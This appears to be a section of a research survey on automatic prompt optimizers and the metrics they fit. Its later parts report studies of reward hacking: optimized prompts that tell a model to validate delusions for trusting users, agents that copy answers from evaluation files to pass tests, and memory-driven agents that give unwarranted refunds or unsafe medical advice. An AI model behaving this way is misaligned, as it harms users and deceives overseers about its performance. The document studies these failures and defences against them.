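A program with four modules still gets only one score, so a failure doesn't reveal which prompt caused it. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues designed MIPRO for this problem, and MIPROv2 is a later version. It works in four steps:

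1. Collect several sets of worked examples for each module from passing runs, as above.
2. Have a model write several instructions for each module. This model reads a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code and some examples of successful runs.
3. Try combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of training data. A statistical model predicts from the scores so far which choices go with high scores, and it suggests the next combination.
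4. From time to time, score the most promising combinations on the full set. At the end, return the best of these.

The prediction step is necessary because there are too many combinations to test. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each of four modules, there are $(18 \times 18)^4$, or about 11 billion. In the comparison with GEPA described below, MIPROv2 ran the program at most 6,926 times on any task. Only the statistical model learns to predict the score, and it isn't part of the program the developer gets back. It also can't improve the instructions, because the search only chooses among existing texts.

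In the 2024 experiments, with Llama 3 8B running the programs, MIPRO beat the other optimizers on five of seven tasks. Which kind of text helped depended heavily on the task:

| Test accuracy | Unoptimized | Instructions only | Examples only | MIPRO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 36.1% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| HotPotQA Conditional | 6.0% | 14.6% | 10.4% | 23.3% |
| Heart Disease | 26.8% | 25.8% | 79.2% | 74.2% |

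Heart Disease asks for a yes-or-no diagnosis from 13 clinical measurements. The starting instruction contained no diagnostic criteria, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suspect that current optimizers have little ability to infer and write such criteria. Adding examples to the prompt nearly tripled the accuracy from 26.8%. The correct cases may have conveyed some of the criteria, but the starting accuracy was far below what random guessing would achieve, so part of the gain probably came from showing the model an acceptable answer format.

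HotPotQA Conditional comes close to testing what happens when the score changes. It keeps the HotPotQA questions but uses a metric that accepts different answer formats for people, dates, places and other kinds of answer. Better instructions added less than a point under the ordinary metric and more than eight under the new one, where they also helped more than examples did. But the format rules came from Opsahl-Ong and colleagues rather than from feedback. They wrote the rules into the starting instruction because their optimizers could not yet infer all of them, so the optimizer only found a more effective wording for a criterion that a person had already supplied.

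### GEPA's loop

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, return to written feedback. Their optimizer, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of candidates. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for the program. One round goes like this:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool, and one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
2. Run the program on three training examples and record the traces.
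3. Call a feedback function, which returns a score and some text. For HotPotQA, the text lists the relevant documents that the program has not yet found.
4. Show a model the module's prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and have it write a new prompt.
5. Run the changed program on the same three examples. If the score rises, evaluate the new candidate on the whole validation set and add it to the pool. Otherwise, discard it.

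When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. The developer supplies the metric and the feedback function, and GEPA doesn't change either of them.

The choice in step 1 is what sets GEPA apart from most earlier optimizers. Suppose the store from the refund example has four customers, three who write in English and one who writes in French, and three candidate prompts with these invented scores:

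| Prompt | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Customer 4 (French) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain our policy in English" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| "Quote our policy in English" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| "Reply in French" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

An optimizer that always works on the best average would develop only "Explain our policy in English". One that keeps the top two would add "Quote our policy in English", which does nothing better than its rival. GEPA instead looks for the best prompt on each example. "Explain our policy in English" leads on three and "Reply in French" on one, so GEPA keeps these two and picks them with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. (It also drops a prompt that only ties for the lead if another prompt is at least as good on every example and better on some.)

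"Reply in French" is a bad prompt for this store, and GEPA won't return it as the final result, because it chooses the final prompt by average score. But of the three prompts, only this one addresses the language of the reply. If GEPA picks it to revise and an English-speaking customer complains, the next version might be "Reply in the customer's language".

Agrawal and colleagues tested this selection rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Choosing parents from the Pareto set (the prompts that score highest on at least one example) raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always choosing the best candidate overall raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the top four raised it by 5.1.

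### Against reinforcement learning

The paper's best-known result is a comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes a model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt the same training example several times and makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. The six tasks were HotPotQA; IFBench, which tests obedience to precise constraints on a reply; HoVer, where a program gathers evidence about a claim from Wikipedia; PUPA, where it gets help from an outside model without leaking the user's private details; and two sets of mathematics problems. Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO only on Qwen3 8B:

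| Qwen3 8B | Unoptimized | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| **Average** | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average and by 19 on HotPotQA, which the abstract rounds up to 20. The abstract also reports up to 35 times fewer rollouts, meaning runs of the program that the metric then scores. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO scored slightly below the unoptimized program on that task, so the figure is a weak basis for comparing efficiency. Over all six tasks, GEPA's budget averaged 3,936 rollouts, about a sixth of GRPO's.

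GRPO won on AIME-2025, by 57 correct answers to 48 in 150 attempts at 30 competition problems. With so few problems, the difference could be chance.

The GEPA abstract's claim of a more than 10% gain over MIPROv2 holds only for some individual tasks. GEPA's average lead was 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 mini. With GPT-4.1 mini, it also beat TextGrad by 6.1 points.

With Qwen3 8B, GEPA's gains over the unoptimized program are between 11 and 20 points on HotPotQA, HoVer and PUPA and less than five points elsewhere. HotPotQA's starting prompts may explain part of the difference. The module that writes the second search query starts with only an instruction to turn the fields "question" and "summary_1" into the field "query". GEPA's feedback named the missing documents, so GEPA could infer the module's purpose and add it to the prompt. GRPO had to improve the module from scores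 alone. A developer's two-sentence explanation of the module's job might have closed some of the gap for both methods, but the paper's baselines don't include one.

Later work suggests the comparison is less one-sided. Wahi cites a 2026 study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive and GRPO did better on some tasks. Wahi recommends separating three explanations: which behaviors a method can produce at all, how efficiently its search finds them, and how much information the feedback contains. GEPA and GRPO differ in all three, so the 2025 results can't show that text is a better place than weights to store what a system has learned.

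*ROMA* (2026) describes GEPA+, a variant of GEPA that reached 32.3% on AIME-2025 with 150 evaluations, while GEPA reached 30.0% with 560. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts.

### Facts, procedures and purposes

GEPA's prompts are long and readable, so it's possible to go through one sentence by sentence. The prompt below is the one that GPT-4.1 mini received for the second HotPotQA search:

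| Content | Kind | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| "First-hop documents often cover one entity or aspect" | Fact about the task | A pattern in the traces |
| A question may ask for an album when the first search found only the song | Fact about the task | A training example |
| "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question" | Procedure | Failed queries |
| Look in the summary for related topics that the first search missed | Procedure | The optimizer model's own advice |
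| The query should find the "missing pieces" | Statement of purpose | Feedback that lists missing documents |

The mixture follows from GEPA's instructions to its optimizer model, which are to provide a detailed description of the task, all "niche and domain specific factual information", and any strategy that generalizes. The stated reason for storing the facts is that the assistant may not have access to them later.

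Facts in the prompt account for much of the improvement in at least one case. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write code for an unusual AMD chip, with feedback that included relevant pages of the technical manual. The resulting prompt includes warnings about functions that don't exist on the chip and the names of the correct header files. With this prompt alone, GPT-4o's programs used 26.9% of the chip's vector capacity on average, compared with 4.3% before and 16.3% when GPT-4o could look things up in the manual. Facts should also be useful to any model that reads them. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad achieved by optimizing prompts on GPT-4.1 mini directly. OPRO's short phrases seemed much more specific to one model.

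The statements of purpose are the best candidates so far for a learned objective. The starting prompt for the second search contains no purpose, so the loop must have added "find the missing pieces". But this purpose concerns documents, as the feedback did, while the metric scores the program's final answer. The text therefore stores a subgoal that usually leads to a good score, not the metric itself.

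On PUPA the prompt matches the metric more closely. The score combines the quality of the reply with a penalty for leaking private details, and the feedback includes both parts. The starting prompt calls for a request that preserves privacy. The first successful rewrite adds an explicit goal "to maximize the quality and relevance" of the request while minimizing leaks, which is nearly a paraphrase of the metric. This rewrite raised the validation score from 82.3 to 91.0. But it also added more than a dozen rules, such as replacing names and dates with general terms, and no experiment has removed the goal while keeping the rules.

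One prompt for Qwen3 8B states a purpose that can't guide the model. It asks for summaries that match an "ideal summary" as "described in the feedback", but that feedback existed only during the search and isn't given to the model that runs the finished prompt.

### One metric, two kinds of rule

IFBench is something like a changed-means test. Its test set uses 58 constraints that don't occur in training, so a habit that satisfied the training constraints may not work there.

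Some of the training requests asked the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. GEPA generalized this for Qwen3 8B, and the finished prompt has the model repeat *every* request first. The prompt for GPT-4.1 mini calls for repetition only "if explicitly requested", and its main instruction is to find and satisfy every constraint in the request.

The Qwen rule records an action that the model keeps taking after the reason for it has gone. With the GPT-4.1 mini rule, a new constraint leads to new behavior without any change to the prompt. Qwen3 8B gained 1.7 points on the new constraints and GPT-4.1 mini gained 8.2. However, the second figure comes from a variant of GEPA that also merges modules from different candidates, and the models differ in many other ways. Even the more flexible prompt doesn't contain the goal, because the constraints arrive with each user's request.

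### Turning the score upside down

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with the score inverted, to select prompts that made GPT-5 mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompt still had to contain the task and the required answer format. The winning version added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It reduced accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of filling in its answer.

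In this experiment the text followed the score, whereas the prompts of Melcer and colleagues stayed good when the feedback contained wrong answers. GEPA accepts a new prompt only if its score improves, and many of Melcer and colleagues' runs had no such check. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the score, because it also changed the optimizer model's task to include adding information like trivia, and it had no control prompt with randomly chosen trivia.

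The winning prompt still contains an instruction to answer the question and doesn't mention failure, which is what the loop optimized for. A reader who tried to infer the score from the prompt's only stated goal would conclude the opposite.

Smaller differences between metrics can also affect the text of the prompt. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The evolved prompt tells the model to output only the boxed answer once it has finished reasoning. The GSM8K examples from 2023 instead put reasoning in the answer field. Both texts suit the way their metric extracts an answer, but they also suit the model, since GPT-3.5 had nowhere else to reason. If a metric has a flaw, the same kind of fitting can produce a prompt that exploits it.

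### Where the comparing happens

During compilation, the optimizers rank candidates only by the metric. GEPA compares candidates by their scores on three examples, then on the validation set, and never by how well they satisfy a purpose written in one of the prompts. After compilation, most modules produce a single output, so there are no alternatives to compare.

One program in the original DSPy paper does compare options. It samples five solutions to a mathematics problem, and another module takes all five as input and produces the final answer. With GPT-3.5 and compiled examples, the program solved 76.0% of the GSM8K test questions, against 72.9% for a program that generates only one solution. But the developers built the comparison into the program, and the optimizer added examples of comparisons that had led to a correct answer. The standard for judging the solutions still comes from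 the question.

The IFBench program has a second module that corrects the first module's reply. In the GPT-4.1 mini version, GEPA's prompt for this module includes a final review of the reply against the user's instructions. The criterion for that review therefore comes from the user's request, not the evolved text. To pass the ranking test, a stored text must itself be the criterion. The PUPA goal of high quality with minimal leakage could be that criterion if a module drafted several requests and used the goal to choose among them, but the PUPA program writes only one.

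## Optimized prompts that spell out how to exploit a flawed score

An optimizer such as GEPA fits a prompt to whatever metric the developer supplies, even if the metric is flawed. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built flaws into three rewards and ran GEPA on each to study reward hacking, which means raising the score through a flaw in it without doing the intended task better. When reinforcement learning teaches a model to hack, the trick ends up in the weights, where it is very hard to read. GEPA changes only the prompt, so Biddulph and Carroll expected the trick to appear there in plain English.

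### Three flawed rewards

One setting uses MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model earns the reward by following the hint when there is one and answering correctly otherwise.

In the sycophancy setting, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, such as that their tiles are tracking them. Each user comes with "memories" of past conversations. Some have followed AI advice without checking it, while others cross-check facts or consult professionals. The model gets a higher score by agreeing with the trusting users, which creates an incentive to sort people by how easily they believe things.

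In the word-chain setting, the model links words through familiar phrases, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then writes a critique of its chain. A language model reads the critique before grading the chain. Describing a link as weak can lower the score, so the model can score higher by describing every link as sound.

If $V$ is the true quality of an output, on the same scale as the score $S$, then Wahi's proxy gap from the first section is

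$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[S(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[V(x,y)]$$

The hinted questions make a simple example. Suppose a model can answer 80% of them correctly. If it ignores the hints, it earns almost nothing on the hinted half. If it follows them, it earns full marks there and gets every one of those questions wrong:

| Policy (invented figures) | Score | True accuracy | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hints | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
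| Follow the hints | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.50 |

A single sentence in the prompt, "follow any hint", would be worth 50 points here.

### The sycophancy prompt, part by part

Biddulph and Carroll print one of GEPA's sycophancy prompts in full, followed by a shorter version. They made the shorter one with an automatic method that removes whatever doesn't contribute to the reward, so a comparison of the two works as an ablation:

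| Part of the prompt | Kind of content | Kept in the short version? |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve "Expert" performance and "maximize reward" | Purpose | No |
| Scan the memories to "Determine the Reality" | Procedure | Yes |
| Skeptics consult doctors or lawyers and cross-check facts | Sorting rule | Yes |
| Believers apply advice "as-is" and act "without review" | Sorting rule | Yes |
| Heavy bold type, no headings, a serious tone | Style | No |
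| For skeptics, deny the evidence and cite psychology or stress | Stance | Yes |
| For believers, confirm the evidence and cite surveillance or quantum mechanics | Stance | Yes |
| One sample reply for each kind of user | Examples | No |

The reference to maximizing reward is the only part of the prompt that could serve as a general objective. The shortening method removed it, and the remaining rules were enough to obtain the reward. Nobody tested GEPA's privacy prompt with its goal removed.

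The goal could hardly have guided the model that runs the finished prompt anyway, because that model is never shown a reward and can't check whether a reply earned one. The word "expert" is equally uninformative, since it probably refers to high-scoring replies that only the optimizer model was shown.

The short prompt that remains is a policy: sort the user, look up the stance, write the reply. If the reward changed to favor honesty with everyone, nothing in that prompt would lead the model to stop validating delusions. But the ablation only tested whether the goal mattered under the original reward, where the procedure already covered every case. A goal would be useful when the procedure stops working, and checking this would require the changed-means test.

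The prompt also doesn't describe its strategy as an exploit. It places the skeptic in a reality of "Science/Materialism" and the believer in one of "Conspiracy/Magic", where the believer's suspicion is "objectively true". A human reader can see that this amounts to telling gullible people what they want to hear. Taken literally, though, it is a false theory that you can tell from a person's habits whether the tiles are really tracking them. The optimizer model may have arrived at this theory because it fits the rewards, like the false but useful claim in the liar-puzzle prompt.

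GEPA also picked up parts of the reward unrelated to the flaw. The sycophancy prompts often include advice to send skeptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward for those users includes a criterion that the reply should suggest talking to a human.

Biddulph and Carroll compared these GEPA prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. They checked whether the prompts described the hack and whether the models' written reasoning before each answer mentioned it. A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described it. In all three settings, trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently. In the sycophancy setting, their reasoning very rarely mentioned that they treated users differently according to trust.

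The comparison favors prompts by design, because Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model can hack without first reasoning about it. Training can store the strategy in the model's weights, whereas GEPA can store it only in the prompt.

### Deleting the exploit

If an exploit is readable, a language model can remove the parts of the prompt that describe it and leave the rest. Biddulph and Carroll call this *sanitization*. It generally lowered the flawed reward, raised the true reward and made the model hack less often. In the invented example above, deleting "follow any hint" would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.40 and raise accuracy from 0.40 to 0.80.

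Biddulph and Carroll also report that the edited prompts preserve legitimate gains, so the loop had stored useful advice alongside the exploit, such as how to find the best answer or structure a reply. A rise in true reward alone would not show this, because it could come just from undoing the exploit's damage.

They illustrate the edit on the short sycophancy prompt, although their experiments didn't combine shortening with sanitization. The edited prompt keeps only the instructions to deny that there is scientific evidence, citing psychology, neuroscience, stress or fatigue, and to give professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy. The model now gives every user the reply previously meant for skeptics.

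The edit removes the rule for exploiting trust, which is much better for the trusting users, but it leaves a general rule of disbelief. That rule is still a policy fitted to this set of conversations, in which people only ask about false or speculative ideas. A tenant who had found a real camera behind a tile might also be told that stress was to blame.

Sanitization works, which is some evidence that the prompts store policies. Deleting a rule removes the behavior it produced, whereas a system with an objective might look for another way to reach that objective. The evidence is weak, because the models couldn't see the reward and had little chance to look for other ways to get it.

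### Exploits that leave little or no trace

Some sanitized prompts still caused hacking, though less than before. Biddulph and Carroll found that the editing model had removed the main description of the hack but missed phrases that encouraged it indirectly. Sample replies can encourage the hack just by showing the behavior.

Single phrases can also lead the model to exploit the score. In the multiple-choice setting, some hints are fake Python scripts that seem to grade the model against a certain answer. When the prompt describes the model as a "logic engine" made to interact with a grading script, the model copies the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy setting, asking for jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tends to produce replies that support the user's delusion with pseudoscience, probably because using this vocabulary leads the model to make the kind of claims that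 usually accompany it.

So the expectation that any strategy GEPA learns must be written out in the prompt is a little too strong. The honey and dolphin trivia in the previous section is a more extreme case.

An optimized prompt can also omit an exploit because the model was already using it. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the task included a request to judge each phrase with "a ruthlessly critical eye". Even before optimization, the model often wrote no self-criticism, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to leave it out. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking the model for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

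If $\pi_0$ is the policy under the starting prompt, the optimized text can account only for the change in the proxy gap, $g(\pi_p) - g(\pi_0)$. The starting gap, $g(\pi_0)$, comes from the model and its surroundings, so a reader won't find it in the optimized prompt.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example from a company's prompt-optimization loops. Agents that reviewed contracts could read a folder of earlier evaluation results. They copied the expected answers from its files and passed all 47 test cases. With the same skill but no access to files or tools, the pass rate was 68.1%. The exploit didn't require an instruction to cheat. It came to light because the agents had passed a case that was impossible by accident, since its answer key required them to flag a single period as a fatal violation.

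Another of Wahi's loops revised the prompt of a model that rated software from 1 to 5. The optimizer model replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model's output then contained no ratings, and the program that read it silently filled in a 3 everywhere. A constant 3 happened to be slightly closer to the reference ratings than the original scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the new prompt. Anyone reading that prompt would notice that the guide was missing, but the error fell because of how the program handled missing ratings.

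Other problems are easy to catch in the text. Over about fifty rounds, Wahi's automatic checks rejected three proposed edits because they contained instructions to read files or run commands.

### The judge's favorite words

Wahi also describes an exploit that required no files or bugs. The task was to find violations in contract clauses and explain them. Each test case contained a human reviewer's decision, the passage they had flagged and their written reason. A judge model compared the system's explanation with the reviewer's reason and passed it if the two were equivalent. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, so the loop produced a prompt that made the system begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of them.

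The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to Wahi, the system's precision in identifying violations didn't change, though the paper gives no figure for it.

These are single runs, and the test sets scored this way contain at most 19 cases each. At that size, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two percentages therefore come from different numbers of cases, unless Wahi pooled several sets. Chance is still unlikely to explain the difference between them, since repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case.

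It is harder to tell whether the explanations got better, got worse or stayed the same, because precision measures whether the system finds the right violations, while the judge was grading its reasons. Wahi also describes the same kind of judge failing a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. Some of the original failures may therefore have been unfair, and the new vocabulary may have corrected part of an earlier mistake in the score. To compute the proxy gap, people would need to grade the explanations from before and after the change.

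The stored preamble is a habit and contains even less of a goal than the sycophancy prompt. It applies to every explanation regardless of the clause, and it would be useless with a judge who favored different words.

### Hack or safety margin?

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tried to measure how often optimizers produce prompts that game their criteria. They used 148 requests with precise constraints, and GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 tries. The optimizers rewrote each request separately, guided by written criteria, until GPT-4o satisfied it reliably. Programs checked the constraints. GPT-4.1 then judged three times whether each rewritten request was a hack, and the majority verdict was used.

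PrefPO, the paper's own method, has a model compare two outputs and then rewrites the prompt that produced the worse one. A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, adds an instruction to change the prompt as little as possible.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacks | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8% | – |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% |

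The judge flagged 19 of the original requests, which no optimizer had touched, so the absolute rates are probably too high. No human checked the flags. Singhal and colleagues recommend relying on the relative differences, and the difference between TextGrad and PrefPO is large. Length may explain part of that difference. TextGrad's prompts grew to almost 15 times the original length and PrefPO's to less than five times, so the judge had much more text in TextGrad's prompts in which to find problems.

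It's also debatable whether every flagged prompt is hacking. In one example, TextGrad turned a request for at least 50 sentences into a request for exactly 65. A reply with 65 sentences satisfies the original request, and the higher target leaves a margin for a model that counts badly. In other cases, the optimizer banned words the user had never objected to. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions make replies worse in ways the checks miss. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the loss. Their flag therefore covers more than prompts that earn points for wrong answers.

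"Exactly 65" is at least a clear case of a means replacing an end. It works as long as the user wants 50 sentences. If the checking program required 70 instead, the rewritten request would fail every time the model followed it.

Singhal and colleagues offer two hypotheses for PrefPO's lower rate. Comparing two outputs may be easier than grading one, and rewriting only the losing prompt may give bad instructions fewer chances to build up.

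### A small change can open a large gap

PrefPO-Minimal has the lowest rate of the three methods, which suggests limiting how far a prompt may move. Wahi's other paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a short counterexample to the idea that staying close to the starting point guarantees a small proxy gap. There are three possible outputs, all worthless, but the score wrongly gives output B one point. The proxy gap is then just the probability of B:

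| Policy | A | B | C | Distance from start | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Near | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |
| Far | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |

Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The far policy moves away from the overrated output, while the near one moves toward it.

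Distance does limit how much the gap can change. If the scoring errors all lie within a range of width $M$, and $d$ is the distance, then

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d/2}$$

In the example, $M$ is 1. The near policy can change the gap by at most 0.08 and raises it by 0.07. The far policy can change it by up to 0.37 and lowers it by 0.18. The formula doesn't apply to the length of an edit, because a one-line instruction can change a model's behavior much more than a long addition does.

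In a slightly larger calculation with five outputs, Wahi uses a restricted family of policies to represent what a prompt can achieve. When the score overrated two rare outputs, the restriction protected against the error, and the highest-scoring policy in the family raised true quality from 0.31 to 0.60. When the score overrated the most common output instead, the restriction didn't help, and the highest-scoring policy cut true quality to 0.04.

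These are invented distributions, but the sycophancy reward resembles the second case. Language models need little encouragement to agree with people.

### Why these scores steered the prompt and wrong labels did not

Flawed rewards clearly shaped GEPA's prompts, and tampered feedback has also been shown to shift optimized prompts. These findings seem to conflict with the experiments of Melcer and colleagues, described in the TextGrad section, where wrong answers in the feedback hardly affected the prompts. Three differences could explain the conflict, and they probably worked together.

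**The flaw can be stated as a rule.** "Follow the hint" is three words long and applies to half the questions, while no rule describes random wrong answers to arithmetic problems. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in reward into differences among responses to the same prompt and differences among prompts. If the answer key is random, all general instructions score about equally badly, so the differences among prompts are tiny and luck determines which one looks best. In the invented hint example, the right instruction scores 50 points higher than the others.

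Wahi's corrupted label from the first section fits this explanation. A bug had marked a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant, and the loop could match that label by deleting the tax rules. The reinforcement learning results also fit. In two of the three settings, no prompt found by GEPA scored as high as the trained models, and Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies are hard to put into words.

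Even if a rule can be put into words, the optimized prompt won't state it unless the optimizer model discovers it. The optimizer never discovered the rule for the science questions whose answers Melcer and colleagues had shifted by one option. A hint, by contrast, is visible in the question itself.

**The optimizer model can see what earns a reward.** GEPA showed it each response with its reward. The model can check a wrong answer against its own knowledge, but a reward for a flattering reply contains no factual claim to check, so the model has less reason to ignore it. When Biddulph and Carroll showed GEPA replies from a model that had already learned to hack through reinforcement learning, GEPA's prompts scored higher, even when the replies didn't include that model's written reasoning.

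**The loop keeps the prompts that score best.** In GEPA, unlike in many of the runs by Melcer and colleagues, a sensible prompt that ignores the hints would score lower than one that follows them. But keeping the best prompts doesn't help if the loop never produces a good one. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, where the score is sound, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

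A statable rule seems the most important of the three, because without one the optimizer model has nothing to write and the loop has nothing to select. The existing experiments can't separate the effects of the other two, since GEPA's runs had both. One could run GEPA on the hinted questions twice, once accepting every edit and once hiding the rewards from the optimizer model but still selecting by score. If "follow the hint" appeared only in the second run, selection would be the main cause.

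## Agents that remember which actions were rated well

An agent with a long-term memory can save each request with the action it took and the rating that followed, then read the most relevant records when a similar request arrives. An optimized prompt, by contrast, usually contains no record of the scores that shaped it. The agent's records also carry over from one customer to the next, while Reflexion's notes last for a single task.

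Let $c$ be the fixed instructions that the developer writes, and let $M$ be the memory, a list of records $(x_i, a_i, s_i)$ of past requests, actions and scores. For a new request $x$, the system retrieves a few records $M_x$ and adds them to the prompt. The policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = q(y \mid c, M_x, x)$$

The scores $s_i$ are now part of what the model reads. If the developer switches off the evaluator, the agent can still see that customers gave high ratings after refunds last week, so it has the information it would need to pursue ratings. A finished OPRO instruction doesn't provide that information.

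### Forty cases with a lopsided memory

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what agents do with such a memory. They used the prompt format of AgentNet, a framework that saves successful and failed attempts. In their main, "static" experiment, they wrote the memories by hand for ten cases each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each memory contained three successes and three failures. No evaluator gave the agent feedback during the test.

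In one service case, the prompt calls the agent "CS-Optimizer-9000" and defines a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of at least 90. The memory includes these figures:

| Past action | Success rate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 99.5% | 98 |
| Offer an alternative | 10% | 45 |
| Pass the customer to a person | 5% | 30 |
| Explain the policy | 2% | 15 |

When a customer then asks about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunds the customer's latest order. In a medical case, the memory lists emergency-room referrals with a success rate of 1% because earlier users resented false alarms. Gemini recommends rest, water and steady breathing to a user with a bullet wound in the chest.

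Shao and colleagues ran the 40 cases three times on seven models. They report that leading models, of which they name GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the well-rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases. That is about right for the three models combined, but they differ widely. In one run, a judge model counted these harmful responses, out of ten per field:

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total (of 40) |
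|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Human judges reached nearly the same totals. The memories are so extreme that the counts are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real company.

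When the memory was replaced by a note saying there was none yet, no model took a harmful action in any case. This result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge was asked whether memory had led the assistant to an inappropriate decision. If the control used the same question, an assistant without a memory could hardly fail. Still, it's easy to believe that none of these models would normally issue a refund when asked a policy question.

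### One refund and a sudden collapse

Shao and colleagues also ran a "dynamic" experiment in which the agent's memory built up automatically. Qwen2.5-72B played both the service agent and the customers, who described a fault or asked about a policy. After each conversation, an evaluator's rating and comments went into the agent's memory. The experiment ran for 100 rounds, and the experimenters gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds.

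The agent's rate of safe behavior was stable until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that this one success taught the agent to associate refunds with high ratings.

The prompt's format could explain why the change was so abrupt. The agent reads a success rate for each action as well as individual records. If this was the first refund on record, the success rate for refunds would have been 100% after a single conversation.

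The timing alone doesn't prove that the refund caused the collapse. A simple check would be to restore the memory from round 60, delete that one record, recalculate the success rates and repeat the ten test requests. It's also unclear how the evaluator rated refunds, because the evaluator prompt in the paper's appendix is for a different scenario, in which only a salesperson who lies about a drone's features gets high scores.

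### Telling the agent not to trust its memory

Shao and colleagues reduced the problem with a short instruction telling the agents that the memories were "for reference only" and that they had to decide independently, based on the current context. Across the static cases, the average share of harmful responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

So the models can partly discount a biased memory when told to, but they still followed it in about half the cases. The instruction left the definition of success in the prompt and doesn't help explain why they followed the memory.

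### Pursuing ratings or copying refunds

An agent might refund everyone because it is trying to get high ratings and has learned that refunds work. Or it might copy whatever action the memory marks as successful, without any aim that the action serves. In the terms of the first section, the agent would have an objective in one case and only a policy in the other. Both explanations fit the published results:

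| Result | If the agent pursues ratings | If the agent copies well-rated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a policy question | Refunds have the best record | A stored refund followed a similar question |
| No harmful actions without a memory | Nothing suggests that refunds beat good service | There is nothing to copy |
| Collapse by round 60 | The agent has discovered a better means | The agent has a new example |
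| Fewer harmful actions after the warning | The agent trusts the ratings less | The agent follows the examples less closely |

Gemini's written justification seems to support the first explanation. In it, Gemini describes a successful interaction as its "primary directive" and cites the 99.5% success rate of refunds. But the prompt puts the action before the justification, so this may be a rationalization. One of the stored refunds also includes the justification that "historical data indicates a 99.5% success rate for this action", so Gemini could have copied the reasoning along with the refund.

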